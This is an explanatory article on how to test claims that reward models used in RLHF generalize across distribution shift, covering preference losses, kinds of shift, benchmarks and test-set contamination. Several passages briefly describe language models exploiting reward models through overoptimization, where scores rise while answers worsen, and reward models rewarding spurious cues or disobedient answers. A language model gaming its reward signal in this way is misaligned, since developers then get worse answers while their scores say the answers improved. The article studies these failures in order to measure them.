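# Testing Claims That Reward Models Generalize Across Distribution Shifts

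## Reward models, distribution shift and what a generalization claim asserts

A reward model scores answers to prompts. Developers use these scores to train large language models. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because the reward model learns from people's judgements about which of two answers is better.

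A reward model learns from a fixed collection of prompts and answers, then scores new ones. Researchers call data in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different one. If the scores no longer reflect quality on OOD data, training a language model on them can teach it to give worse answers. Many papers therefore propose a method or model that "generalizes better". These claims are hard to check because a source can differ from the training data in many ways, and small choices in experimental design can determine which method performs best.

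### How a reward model learns from preference pairs

Developers train a reward model on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a label that marks the better answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual design, in which developers add a small linear layer to an existing language model. The layer turns the model's internal representation of the last token into a single number, r(x, y), the score of answer y to prompt x.

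A statistical model of paired comparisons, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects scores to choices. It sets the probability that a judge prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ at

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the two answers score 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the reward model gives the first answer a 69% chance of being the preferred one. The loss on a pair is −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where y_c is the answer the annotator chose and y_r is the one the annotator rejected. If the annotator chose the first answer, the loss is 0.37. If the annotator chose the second, the loss is 1.17, and the correction to the scores is more than twice as large. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs. A reward model trained with this loss and no added robustness method is the baseline that new methods have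 to outperform.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding a constant to the scores, even a different one for each prompt, changes no predicted preference. Raw scores on different datasets are therefore not comparable. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) scored three public preference datasets with one reward model in *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon. The chosen answers averaged 17.06 on one dataset and −4.23 on another, and they warn against ranking the datasets by these numbers. For the same reason, a fall in average score on new data is not evidence that a reward model has failed there.

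Researchers measure pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. Guessing gives 50%. The measure works for any system that can choose between two answers, and *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) applies it on five benchmarks to reward models built in quite different ways. Some benchmarks offer more than two answers. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly asks for the one correct answer among four, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between scores, so a pair scored 1.2 and 0.4 counts the same as a pair scored 1.2 and 1.19, although the optimization algorithm that later uses the scores may treat them very differently.

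### Implicit rewards, judges and rubrics

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but the trained model still defines a reward, β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). Here π is the probability of answer y to prompt x under the trained model, π_ref is its probability under the model before DPO, and β is a constant that controls how far the two may diverge. An answer scores high if training has made it more likely. The full derivation adds a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. Researchers can therefore measure a DPO-trained model's pairwise accuracy on the same pairs they use to test other reward models.

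A language model can also act as a judge. The developer gives it a prompt with instructions, the user's question and two answers, and it writes a short explanation followed by a verdict. Developers often call a model trained for this a generative reward model, in contrast to a scalar model, which outputs one number. Lambert writes that judges tend to score lower than scalar models on reward-model benchmarks, but in the results of Malik and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, has the highest average, half a point above the best scalar model.

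Language-model developers in 2026 use both scalar and generative reward models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that for tasks without checkable answers, it has replaced scalar reward models with the language model in training, which judges its own answers. *GLM-5* (2026) describes combining fixed rules, trained outcome reward models and generative ones, on the grounds that outcome models give steady signals but are easier to exploit, while generative models are harder to exploit but give noisier scores. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a generative reward model compares each answer with a fixed reference answer. Chang and colleagues still use a scalar model, the openly available Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, for the last stage of training.

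Many of these systems score answers against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) write the reward as a weighted sum of the scores on the individual criteria. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), for example, combines a judge's grades on five dimensions, each from 1 to 5, with automatic correctness checks in a ratio of nine to one.

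Rubrics make the standard explicit, but they do not remove the problem of shift. Most methods fix the rubric, or the model that writes it, before training starts. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) argues that the rubric then cannot adapt as the language model's answers change. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRL*, identify a failure in which higher rubric scores no longer correspond to better answers. The judge also adds noise. For *RAR²* (2026), researchers at Tencent and several universities had a judge apply each criterion repeatedly to the same answer, and found that criteria with unstable verdicts made up more than 40% of the training signal on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Claims that a judge or a rubric generalizes therefore need testing as much as claims about a scalar model do.

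### Why a reward model works off its training distribution

Using a reward model changes the answers it has to score. The simplest use is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose one answer in a hundred has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above every answer without the flaw. A randomly drawn pair contains a flawed answer about 2% of the time, so the flaw barely affects pairwise accuracy. Best-of-100 sampling from the same language model returns a flawed answer 63% of the time.

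Reinforcement learning goes further because it changes the language model itself. After each batch of scored answers, the algorithm raises the probability of those that scored well, so the next batch comes from a slightly different model. The answers soon come from a language model that did not exist when the annotators labelled their pairs. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the answer probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The penalty slows this drift but does not stop it, and past some point answers can get worse as their scores rise, which researchers call overoptimization.

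The prompts change as well. A team that downloads a reward model will normally apply it to prompts it chooses itself, as Chang and colleagues did. They tried the Skywork model on several sets of prompts and found it useful on one and harmful on another. With prompts from HelpSteer3, a varied public dataset, the reward rose slowly while the language model got worse at scientific reasoning and instruction following. They also ruled out prompts with complex constraints and prompts for tool-using agents, because the reward model could not assess the answers reliably. They settled on simpler conversational prompts from the dataset HH-RLHF. Training on these raised the language model's win rate on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2, a chat benchmark, from 83.1% to 89.1%. The reward model's developers could not have known which prompts a later user would pick.

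### Three claims that papers run together

"Generalizes better" can mean that one training method generalizes better than another, that a finished model is robust, or that one finished model ranks above another, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) make a claim about a training method, GRM. It keeps the language model's original text-generating layer alongside the new scoring layer and trains both, so that learning preferences does less damage to what the model had already learned. They trained a two-billion-parameter model on 400,000 pairs from one collection, with and without GRM. The variant they recommend raised accuracy on held-out pairs from that collection from 72.1% to 73.2%. On two outside datasets, it raised accuracy from 73.4% to 79.8% and from 71.2%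 to 73.4%.

Other people will run a method on other data, so one good reward model is not enough evidence for it. Each comparison must give the rival methods the same training pairs, starting model and tuning budget, meaning the number of configurations and the amount of compute that each may use before the final test. The evidence also needs to include repeated runs, several starting models and more than one shift. A method that adds five points of accuracy on all data yields a better reward model, but it does not narrow the accuracy gap between familiar and unfamiliar data. "Generalizes better" can mean higher OOD accuracy or a smaller drop in accuracy outside the training distribution, and a paper should specify which.

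*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) comes close to the second meaning. It compares ordinary reward models with DPO's implicit rewards, using three starting models and three random seeds. On in-distribution data, the ordinary reward model did better in 52% of the comparisons. On out-of-distribution data, it did better in more than 90%, and the implicit reward was less accurate by 3% on average and by 7% at most. Because the two were nearly level on in-distribution data, the out-of-distribution result is more likely to reflect a difference in how they handle shift than a general difference in quality.

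A claim that a finished model is robust can be made without comparing it to another model. *DeepSeek-V4* makes such a claim when it credits its self-judging model with "highly robust scoring". Testing the claim requires stating which prompts and answers it covers and what accuracy is good enough, preferably before seeing results. Averages are weak evidence because they can hide failures. A reward model that reaches 95% on nine kinds of data and 45% on a tenth averages 90%, yet does worse than a coin flip on the tenth. The claim should therefore be judged by the worst result within its stated range, where a single bad failure refutes it. Chang and colleagues' experience with HelpSteer3 would refute a claim of robustness on all prompts, but not one limited to simple conversation.

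Benchmarks produce rankings. The evidence for a ranking is in one respect easier to get, because nobody needs to equalize training data or tuning budgets to find out which of two finished models scores higher. But the test items must be new to both models, numerous enough to distinguish a difference in scores from noise, and mixed in a way that resembles the intended use. The mix alone can determine which model ranks higher. Malik and colleagues average six domains with equal weight, which puts Gemini 2.5 Flash at 77.2 and the scalar model QRM-Gemma-2-27B at 76.7. Weighting the domains by their number of prompts puts the scalar model ahead, 83.0 to 78.9. Gemini's first place comes largely from precise instruction following, a domain with 160 of the 1,865 prompts. Malik and colleagues caution that the top scorer will not necessarily be the best choice for RLHF.

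None of the three claims implies another. A released GRM model with eight billion parameters scores 67.7 in the same benchmark, below a Skywork model of equal size at 73.1. The two have different starting models and the benchmark does not hold their training constant, so the gap does not count against GRM as a method. A first place would not have vindicated the method either, because better data could have produced it. Even the top-ranked model may be unreliable, since the best scores in precise instruction following are only a little above 55%.

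### The precedent in image classification

Machine-learning researchers faced this problem earlier with image classifiers. Domain generalization studies how to learn from several data sources and predict well on a source never seen in training. A typical experiment trains a classifier on photographs, paintings and cartoons and tests it on sketches. The field produced many specialized methods and reported gains over empirical risk minimization (ERM), which minimizes the average error on the pooled training data and corresponds to the plain baseline for reward models. Many of those gains shrank or vanished when DomainBed, a common test bed published in 2020, tuned the methods and ERM by the same procedure. The parallel with reward models is imperfect, because the correct label for an image doesn't depend on its style, whereas two groups of annotators may honestly disagree about which answer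 is better. But in both cases the researcher has to choose settings for a source whose labels can't be used until the final test.

How strict a test must be depends on which of the three claims it is meant to support. A team choosing between two finished reward models needs test data that resemble its own prompts, but the models need not have had equal tuning budgets. A researcher proposing a new training loss does need equal tuning budgets, along with many more training runs, but has less need for test data that match a particular team's prompts.

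## The kinds of shift a reward model meets

Testing any of these claims requires data that differ from the training data. Preference data can differ in three places, and a reward model that handles a change in one may fail when another changes.

### Three factors, three shifts

A source of preference pairs produces each pair in three steps. A prompt x arrives, one or more writers produce two answers y₁ and y₂, and a judge supplies the label ℓ that marks the better one. The probability of the whole record is a product with one factor for each step:

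P(x, y₁, y₂, ℓ) = P(x) · P(y₁, y₂ | x) · P(ℓ | x, y₁, y₂).

Prompt shift is a change in P(x), as when a reward model trained on casual conversation is used to score answers to questions about tax law. Response shift is a change in P(y₁, y₂ | x), as when a new language model answers the old prompts. Preference shift is a change in P(ℓ | x, y₁, y₂), as when new annotators like brevity and so judge the same two answers to the same prompt differently. Any difference between two data sources must involve at least one of these factors, and real sources usually differ in all three.

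Statistics textbooks divide shifts more coarsely, into covariate shift, where the inputs change but the probability of each label given the input stays the same, and concept shift, where that probability changes. The input to a preference judgement is the prompt and both answers, so prompt shift and response shift are both covariate shift, and preference shift is concept shift. Optimizing a language model against the scores makes its answers drift, which is a response shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls this drift the alignment analogue of covariate shift.

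### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Covariate shift covers two different situations. The test data may contain something new, such as answers in a language absent from training, or only familiar things in new combinations. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines both situations for image classification and provides a measure of each. It assumes a fixed labelling rule that depends on some features and ignores others. For example, an aeroplane's colour does not affect its label. For a reward model, correctness might be a feature that determines the label, and length one that does not.

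Let z be a feature the rule ignores, with density p(z) in the training data and q(z) in the test data. Some values of z occur in only one of the two sources (call this set S), and the rest occur in both (call this set T). Ye and colleagues define

diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz,

correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz,

where y runs over the labels. Both lie between 0 and 1. Diversity shift counts features that are new or have disappeared. Correlation shift counts familiar features that now go with different labels, and the square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either source. A mere change in proportions, say from 90% short prompts to 10%, adds nothing to either measure as long as short prompts occur in both sources and go with the same labels.

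Answer length can illustrate correlation shift. Suppose every pair has a longer and a shorter answer, and the longer one comes first half the time. The longer answer is better in 80% of pairs in the training data and 30% in the test data. The feature z is the position of the longer answer. Both positions are equally common in both datasets, so the diversity shift is zero. For each position, the label probabilities move from 80/20 to 30/70. The absolute differences sum to 1, which is multiplied by a weight of √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. Adding the results for the two positions gives 1, and half of that is the correlation shift, 0.5.

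One reward model evaluated on these data always picks the longer answer, and is right on 80% of held-out training pairs but only 30% of test pairs. Another judges content and is right on 75% of both. The length rule therefore scores five points higher on the held-out training pairs and 45 points lower on the test pairs. More pairs from the training source would not correct the ranking, because length is a good predictor there.

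The correlation between length and preference can reverse because the answers change, even if the judges value the same things. Suppose the stronger of two answer-writing models is the wordier one in training, but the weaker is wordier in the test. Judges who reward correctness both times will tend to prefer longer answers in training and shorter ones in the test. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a study of additive models, treats correlation shift as a shift in a hidden variable that drives both the feature and the label. Here that variable is which model wrote the answer. The same reversal would appear if the training judges liked length for its own sake and the test judges disliked it. That would be preference shift, but pairwise accuracy would look the same in both cases.

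Methods that help with one kind of shift often do not help with the other. Ye and colleagues compared ERM with 15 specialized methods on four image datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. A method gained a point for each dataset where its accuracy was above ERM's error bar and lost one where it was below. Three methods scored above ERM under diversity shift and below it under correlation shift, two did the opposite, and none scored above it under both. The accuracy margins were often under a percentage point, so the exact order means little. Results on individual datasets show the contrast more clearly. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features whose relation to the label is stable across sources. It reached 60.2% on Colored MNIST, compared with 29.9% for ERM. Colored MNIST is a toy dataset of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the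 label in training but is misleading in the test. On CelebA, a more realistic dataset of faces, IRM reached 85.4% and ERM 87.2%.

### Changing the prompts or the answers

Early evidence on how prompt and response shift affect reward models comes from LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They tested an OpenAssistant reward model, built on the small text encoder DeBERTa, on pairs of English summaries. They then machine-translated the prompts, the answers or both into French, Spanish and German. The numbers are out of date, since developers now build reward models on far larger language models, but the design is still a clear way to separate the two shifts.

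| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Calibration error measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. LeVine and colleagues sorted the predictions into ten bins by confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. A bin with 80% confidence and 60% accuracy has a gap of 20 points.

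Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, translating the answers by 6.6, and translating both by 7.9, slightly less than the sum. Translating the prompts probably had a smaller effect because both answers share the same prompt, so a reward model can often rank them without relying on it. LeVine and colleagues found that even prompts made of random words lowered accuracy less than they expected. This is a concern for summaries, because checking whether a summary is faithful requires the original text. Some of the loss from translated answers may also come from the translation software, which can make a good summary harder to distinguish from a slightly worse one.

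Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, separated the two shifts without translating anything. They built four test sets by crossing familiar or new prompts with familiar or new answer-writing models. Instead of people, an existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplied all the labels, which kept the standard of judgement fixed. They used Kendall's τ to measure agreement, which is the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. On new prompts, the plain baseline reached a τ of 0.705 with familiar answer-writing models and 0.587 with new ones. If there are no ties, these values correspond to pairwise accuracies of about 85% and 79%, so unfamiliar answer-writing models lowered accuracy by about six points. The two studies used very different models and data, but both found that reward models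 are vulnerable to a change in the answers.

Prompt wording can still matter a great deal when a model scores one item at a time. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested models that rate a recorded robot's progress toward a written goal from 1 to 5, rewording the goal while keeping the recording fixed. A recording counted as contradictory if one wording earned a 1 or 2 and another a 4 or 5. GPT-5.1 gave contradictory scores on 15.3% of recordings when only synonyms changed, on 20.4% when the sentence structure changed, and on 30.0% when the goal switched between describing the action and describing the end state. The three kinds of rewording used different sets of recordings, which may partly explain the rise, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was slightly more consistent on the third kind than on the first. A dedicated reward model with four billion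 parameters gave contradictory scores on only 3.4% to 8.6% of recordings. An error that shifts both answers' scores equally cancels out in a pairwise test but remains in a single score, so low sensitivity to prompts in pairwise tests may not carry over to uses that depend on the score itself.

### Turning a useful cue against the model

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built 69 shifts of two broad types. "Extreme" shifts change the subject, difficulty, language or format. "Probing" shifts target a particular wrong lesson a reward model might have learned. The results, mostly for Meta's LLaMA-30B, are dated, but the contrast between the types is still useful. After training on Python problems, the reward model judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy. After training on ordinary instructions and exam questions, it often preferred a blatantly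 disobedient answer if the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. Larger models did better on extreme shifts but, on average, no better on probing ones.

The two types correspond roughly to diversity and correlation shift. In an extreme shift, much of the content is new, but the cues that worked in training may still work. A probing shift often reverses a cue. In one of them, the preferred answer is always the shorter one in training and always the longer one in the test, which gives a correlation shift of 1 if the two sources are otherwise alike. Clymer and colleagues also found a broader cue, the probability that the untuned language model assigns to each answer. Across the test data, the trained reward model agreed with the correct label 66% of the time and with a rule that picks the more probable answer 70% of the time. A reward model can therefore succeed on an extreme shift by relying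 on a cue that still works when the subject changes.

Clymer and colleagues chose 15 of the 69 shifts for the GENIES benchmark, a mix of extreme and probing ones. Mass Mean Shift, which scores answers along a direction in the model's internal activations, did best overall but was close to chance or below it on 6 of the 15. They chose shifts on which standard fine-tuning did badly, so this result does not estimate how often reward models fail, and the comparison puts fine-tuning at a disadvantage. They measure each method's gain over the untuned rule as a share of the accuracy the model can reach. On the 15 shifts, Mass Mean Shift gained 12% and fine-tuning 4%. In separate averages for each type, the two tied at 7% on extreme shifts, and Mass Mean Shift led by 14% to 9% on probing ones.

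*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) rewrites items from an existing benchmark, RewardBench, in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. Some rewrites imitate everyday noise, such as typos and paraphrases, while others are deliberate traps, such as adding the comment "# bad" after every line of correct code. Wu and colleagues also found an accidental cue in RewardBench's mathematics items, where the correct answer is always in a LaTeX box and the wrong one under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered accuracy from over 95% to 73% in one case, so at least a fifth of the correct choices had depended on the format. Of seven scalar models, the one with the highest accuracy on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 rewrites.

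They then trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores, and compared it with a standard one.

| Part of the benchmark | Standard model, original → rewritten | Paraphrase-trained model, original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

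The paraphrase-trained model has a smaller drop in accuracy than the standard model in every row, and it is more accurate on rewritten items in three of the four. On safety, its drop is smaller but its accuracy on rewritten items is lower, so whether it generalizes better depends on which of the two measures is meant. It is also less accurate on the original items in every row, so a team whose data resemble those items would do better with the standard model.

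### What controlled shifts and mixed datasets can each show

In all these experiments, the researchers changed something specific and kept the rest fixed. If accuracy falls and the labels are still valid, the change caused the fall. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) tests length the same way. It derives rewrites from 300 benchmark pairs, with equal content but different lengths, so any consistent preference for the longer version is a bias.

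Rewriting can change meaning, so the condition about valid labels needs checking. Jeung and colleagues had three language models screen every rewording and compared their decisions with human ones on a sample of 210. Screening removed 24 of the 25 rewordings that people considered changed in meaning, but also 17 that people accepted. A controlled shift may also never occur in practice. LeVine and colleagues also tested randomly inserted, deleted and replaced words, and state that these do not represent any real-world shift. A method can pass such a test by handling that one alteration well.

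Testing on a different dataset avoids this problem but makes the result hard to explain. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) study weak-to-strong training, in which a small reward model labels the data for a larger one. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, training on one and testing on the others in the same group. On the other datasets, the larger models fell 5.5 to 8.1 points short of a ceiling set by training on the original labels, depending on the training method. Weak labels explained only 0.2 to 2.8 of those points. The remaining 5.2 or so persisted even when the models were trained on the original labels. Le and colleagues say they cannot divide this remainder among prompts, answer styles, annotation procedures and preferences, because all of these may change from one dataset to the next.

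They also found that the best method depends on the test dataset. With a Llama model trained on HelpSteer3, their own method, which keeps the model's internal representations close to those of the pretrained model, beat the small labelling model by 8.2 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data. A rival method, which keeps the model's weights close to their old values, beat it by 4.2 points. On UltraFeedback, the rival did better, gaining 9.0 points to their method's 7.9. Testing on only one of these datasets would give the wrong idea of which method does better on the other, and nothing in the design explains the reversal.

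A mixture can show whether a gain survives the combined changes in a real new source, including changes nobody thought to design. Chang and colleagues' trouble with HelpSteer3 prompts is an example. Averaging over a mixture can also hide a trade-off. Hong and colleagues propose a penalty that keeps the average score in each training batch near zero. On the benchmark RM-Bench, their strongest setting raised accuracy on hard pairs, whose answers differ subtly, from 47.8% to 55.7%, but lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy went from 70.1% to 70.0%. Researchers therefore need controlled shifts to support a claim about why a method works. To support a claim that it will help on new data, they need to test it on several independent datasets and report the results for each separately.

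### When the standard itself changes

Under prompt shift and response shift, the standard that defines the better answer stays the same, so better data or a better method could in principle correct a reward model's errors. Under preference shift, the standard itself changes. Suppose two groups judge the same pairs, each with a brief and a detailed answer of otherwise equal quality. Group A prefers the brief answer in 70% of pairs and group B in 30%. A reward model trained on group A's labels does best on them by always choosing the brief answer. Its accuracy is then 70% on group A's labels but 30% on group B's, even though it has learned everything the training data could teach about this choice. If a test pools the two groups equally, any reward model that has no information about who is judging will score 50% on average.

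Comparisons between methods become misleading in the same way. On group B's labels, a reward model that guesses at random scores 50%, which is 20 points higher than the model that learned group A's preferences. A method could seem to generalize better because it learned less. Ye and colleagues' framework excludes this case because its fixed labelling rule guarantees that some features predict the label equally well in both sources. Without such features, the training data contain no information about which way the new group will differ.

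Low accuracy on a new source therefore has to be judged against the highest accuracy attainable there. Even within one group, disagreement limits accuracy, to 70% in the example. Clymer and colleagues had a student check samples from seven of their datasets. The student agreed with the labels 93.8% of the time on average, but only 61% of the time on a dataset that requires guessing which of two online forum comments received more votes. A reward model with 60% accuracy on that dataset would do nearly as well as the student.

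A researcher can separate preference shift from the other two by labelling the new pairs twice, once by the original standard and once by the new one. Suppose a reward model has 75% accuracy on familiar data, but on new pairs it agrees with the original annotators 72% of the time and with the new annotators 60% of the time. The new prompts and answers then account for three points of the drop, and the new standard for the other twelve. Hong and colleagues similarly held the standard constant by using a single labelling model, although that model may be unreliable on unfamiliar answers. Le and colleagues' datasets came with their own labels, so some of the 5.2 points that remained in their study may be genuine disagreement between annotators.

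Some differences in preference stop conflicting once the user states them. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark built on this idea. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each answer, a language model then wrote a prompt that makes that answer the most suitable of the four. For example, a terse legal definition of armed robbery fits a request for precise wording, while a chatty explanation fits a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

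Each answer is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three. A reward model that ignores the prompt ranks the four answers the same way every time, so its top answer wins three comparisons when it is the right one, the second wins two, the third wins one and the last wins none. That makes 6 of 12, or 50%, and the model picks the best of four 25% of the time. By comparison, the best of 24 reward models reached 70.0% on pairs, and the best result for choosing among four was 49.3%. Zhou and Li also report how often a model ranks the answers identically under all three phrasings of a prompt. This measure should be reported with accuracy, because a model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent.

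Of the three factors, this mostly tests prompt shift. The standard is always to satisfy the stated request, so the errors are real errors. The benchmark does not cover users who type the same prompt but want different things. For them, a reward model needs more information about the user. A paper that claims generalization across preferences should specify what information its model receives and whose judgement counts as correct.

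### How large is a shift?

Two tests are easier to compare if the size of each shift is known. The fall in accuracy is a poor measure of size because the new data may be harder. Clymer and colleagues correct for difficulty by dividing the model's accuracy on the new data by the accuracy the same model reaches when tuned on such data. The model's 84% accuracy on US history was 87% of the accuracy it reached when tuned on that subject. This ratio better measures how well the model transferred, but it still does not measure how different the data are. Ye and colleagues also warn that the size of a diversity or correlation shift does not indicate how difficult it is.

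In a controlled experiment, the researcher can set the size of a shift directly. LeVine and colleagues altered each word with a chosen probability and raised that probability in steps. Translation affected the reward model about as much as altering 15% of the words. With small alterations to the answers, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With large ones, confidence fell too, and calibration ended up better than on the original data. A model that can no longer tell which answer is better, and gives each a 50% chance, is perfectly calibrated. Good calibration far from the training data is therefore no evidence that a reward model still works there. LeVine and colleagues add that after heavy alteration the original label may no longer be correct.

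Existing datasets can be compared by their texts. *Rethinking GA2Ms* describes how BOSS, a benchmark for language tasks, measures the distance between datasets by the similarity of their sentence embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. This can detect a new topic or style, but a distance computed from the texts alone misses correlation shift. For example, reversing every label in a preference dataset would leave the texts unchanged, so the distance would be zero.

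Ye and colleagues' estimator uses the labels as well. They train a neural network to tell which source an example and its label came from, and keep the features it learns. They then estimate each source's density over those features, separate the regions that only one source occupies from those that both occupy, and compute the two integrals. Across versions of Colored MNIST in which the link between colour and label differed more and more between sources, the estimated correlation shift rose from 0.00 to 0.67 while the diversity shift stayed at zero. The earth mover's distance, a general measure of how far apart two distributions are, rose only from 0.06 to 0.08. The estimator needs labelled examples from both sources, which preference datasets have. But it counts any change in how features relate to labels as correlation shift, which on preference data would include a real change in the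 standard for judging responses.

The reward model's own scores can help detect unfamiliar inputs with less effort. LeVine and colleagues computed −log(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) from the scores of the two answers, expecting unfamiliar inputs to receive low scores. This number distinguished a translated example from a familiar one 73% of the time when only the answers were translated and 63% of the time when only the prompt was, compared with 50% for guessing. But the training loss does not fix the overall level of the scores, so they may be low on a new dataset for reasons unrelated to unfamiliarity.

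Theory suggests measuring shift relative to the language model that will use the reward. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives an error bound in which the part due to shift depends on the reward model's training error and on a coverage coefficient, which describes the mismatch between the reward model's training data and the answers the language model writes. Because the coefficient depends on the language model, the same preference pairs can closely match one team's use but not another's.

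## Whether the test data are really unseen

Every test described so far assumes that the reward model was not trained on the test data. Researchers often rely on a dataset's name or description as evidence of this. For example, *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the queries in its benchmark as out-of-distribution. But a dataset can only be out-of-distribution relative to particular training data, so the description may be right for one reward model and wrong for another. Several of the top models on the RewardBench leaderboard had been trained on prompts that match prompts in the benchmark.

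The effect of overlap between the training and test data depends on what they share. If a test pair appears in the training data with its label, the reward model can memorize the label. If only the prompt appears, the model hasn't seen the label, but the test no longer measures prompt shift. Researchers also learn little about response shift if the same language models wrote the responses in both datasets, and little about preference shift if the same annotator labelled both.

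### How preference datasets absorb one another

Many open preference datasets reuse older prompts. The table combines descriptions from Lin and colleagues and from *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), a report on a family of open reward models and their training data.

| Dataset | Source of the prompts | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Conversations between people and an Anthropic model | People |
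| Chatbot Arena Conversations | Users of Chatbot Arena, April to June 2023 | People |
| UltraFeedback | FLAN, ShareGPT, Evol-Instruct, UltraChat, FalseQA, TruthfulQA | GPT-4 |
| Nectar | UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF, lmsys-chat-1M, ShareGPT, Evol-Instruct, FLAN | GPT-4 |
| Preference 700K | Eight datasets, including UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF | Mixed, more than half from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| Skywork 80K | HelpSteer2, OffsetBias, WildGuardMix and four Magpie datasets | People, GPT-4 and the reward model ArmoRM |

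Training on UltraFeedback and testing on Nectar involves little prompt shift or preference shift, though the answers may differ. Nectar takes prompts from UltraFeedback and shares three more sources with it, and GPT-4 labelled both. Training on HH-RLHF and testing on Nectar at least changes the annotator. Training on HH-RLHF and testing on Chatbot Arena, or the reverse, is a better test because the two have no listed source in common.

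Merged collections make the problem worse. Unified-Feedback pools several existing preference datasets in one format, so a test on any of its components is in-distribution for a reward model trained on the whole. A reward model's name can also be misleading about its training data. *UltraFeedback* (2023) introduces UltraRM, a reward model trained on the UltraFeedback dataset together with Anthropic's helpfulness data, Stanford's SHP and OpenAI's summarization data. None of those three can serve as an OOD test for UltraRM.

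Some preference datasets also contain whole benchmarks. TruthfulQA, which tests whether language models repeat popular misconceptions, makes up 1.27% of UltraFeedback according to *TODO* (2024), a study of preference data with ties. That is about 800 of UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts, and nearly all of TruthfulQA's 817 questions. Lin and colleagues mention a cleaned version of UltraFeedback that leaves these prompts out.

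Shared annotators are harder to notice because the texts may have nothing in common. ArmoRM labeled all the Magpie pairs in Skywork 80K, which make up 73% of the dataset. Hong and colleagues also used ArmoRM to label their four test sets. A reward model trained on Skywork 80K would therefore be tested on labels from the same annotator that labeled most of its training data, even if none of the test prompts or answers appeared in training.

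### The overlap with RewardBench

The best-documented case of overlap is the first version of Skywork 80K. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, Nathan Lambert found matches in it for 673 of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts. Mathematics and code account for 530 of them. The 297 code matches probably come from about 50 problems, because RewardBench repeats the same coding problems in six programming languages and the matches are spread almost evenly over the six.

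Most of the matching training prompts were in Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset. The Magpie technique gives a chat model a template with the user's question left blank, and the model writes a question to fill it. Nobody had put benchmark prompts into the dataset, but Lambert suspects that Meta had trained the generating model, Llama 3.1 405B, on some of them, so that it reproduced them. Some prompts also went from training data into the benchmark, because RewardBench includes items from an older benchmark, LLMBar, which had taken some of its prompts from the popular training set Alpaca.

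Liu and colleagues, who built Skywork 80K, ran Lambert's script on two other datasets and on a cleaned version of their own.

| Training data | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
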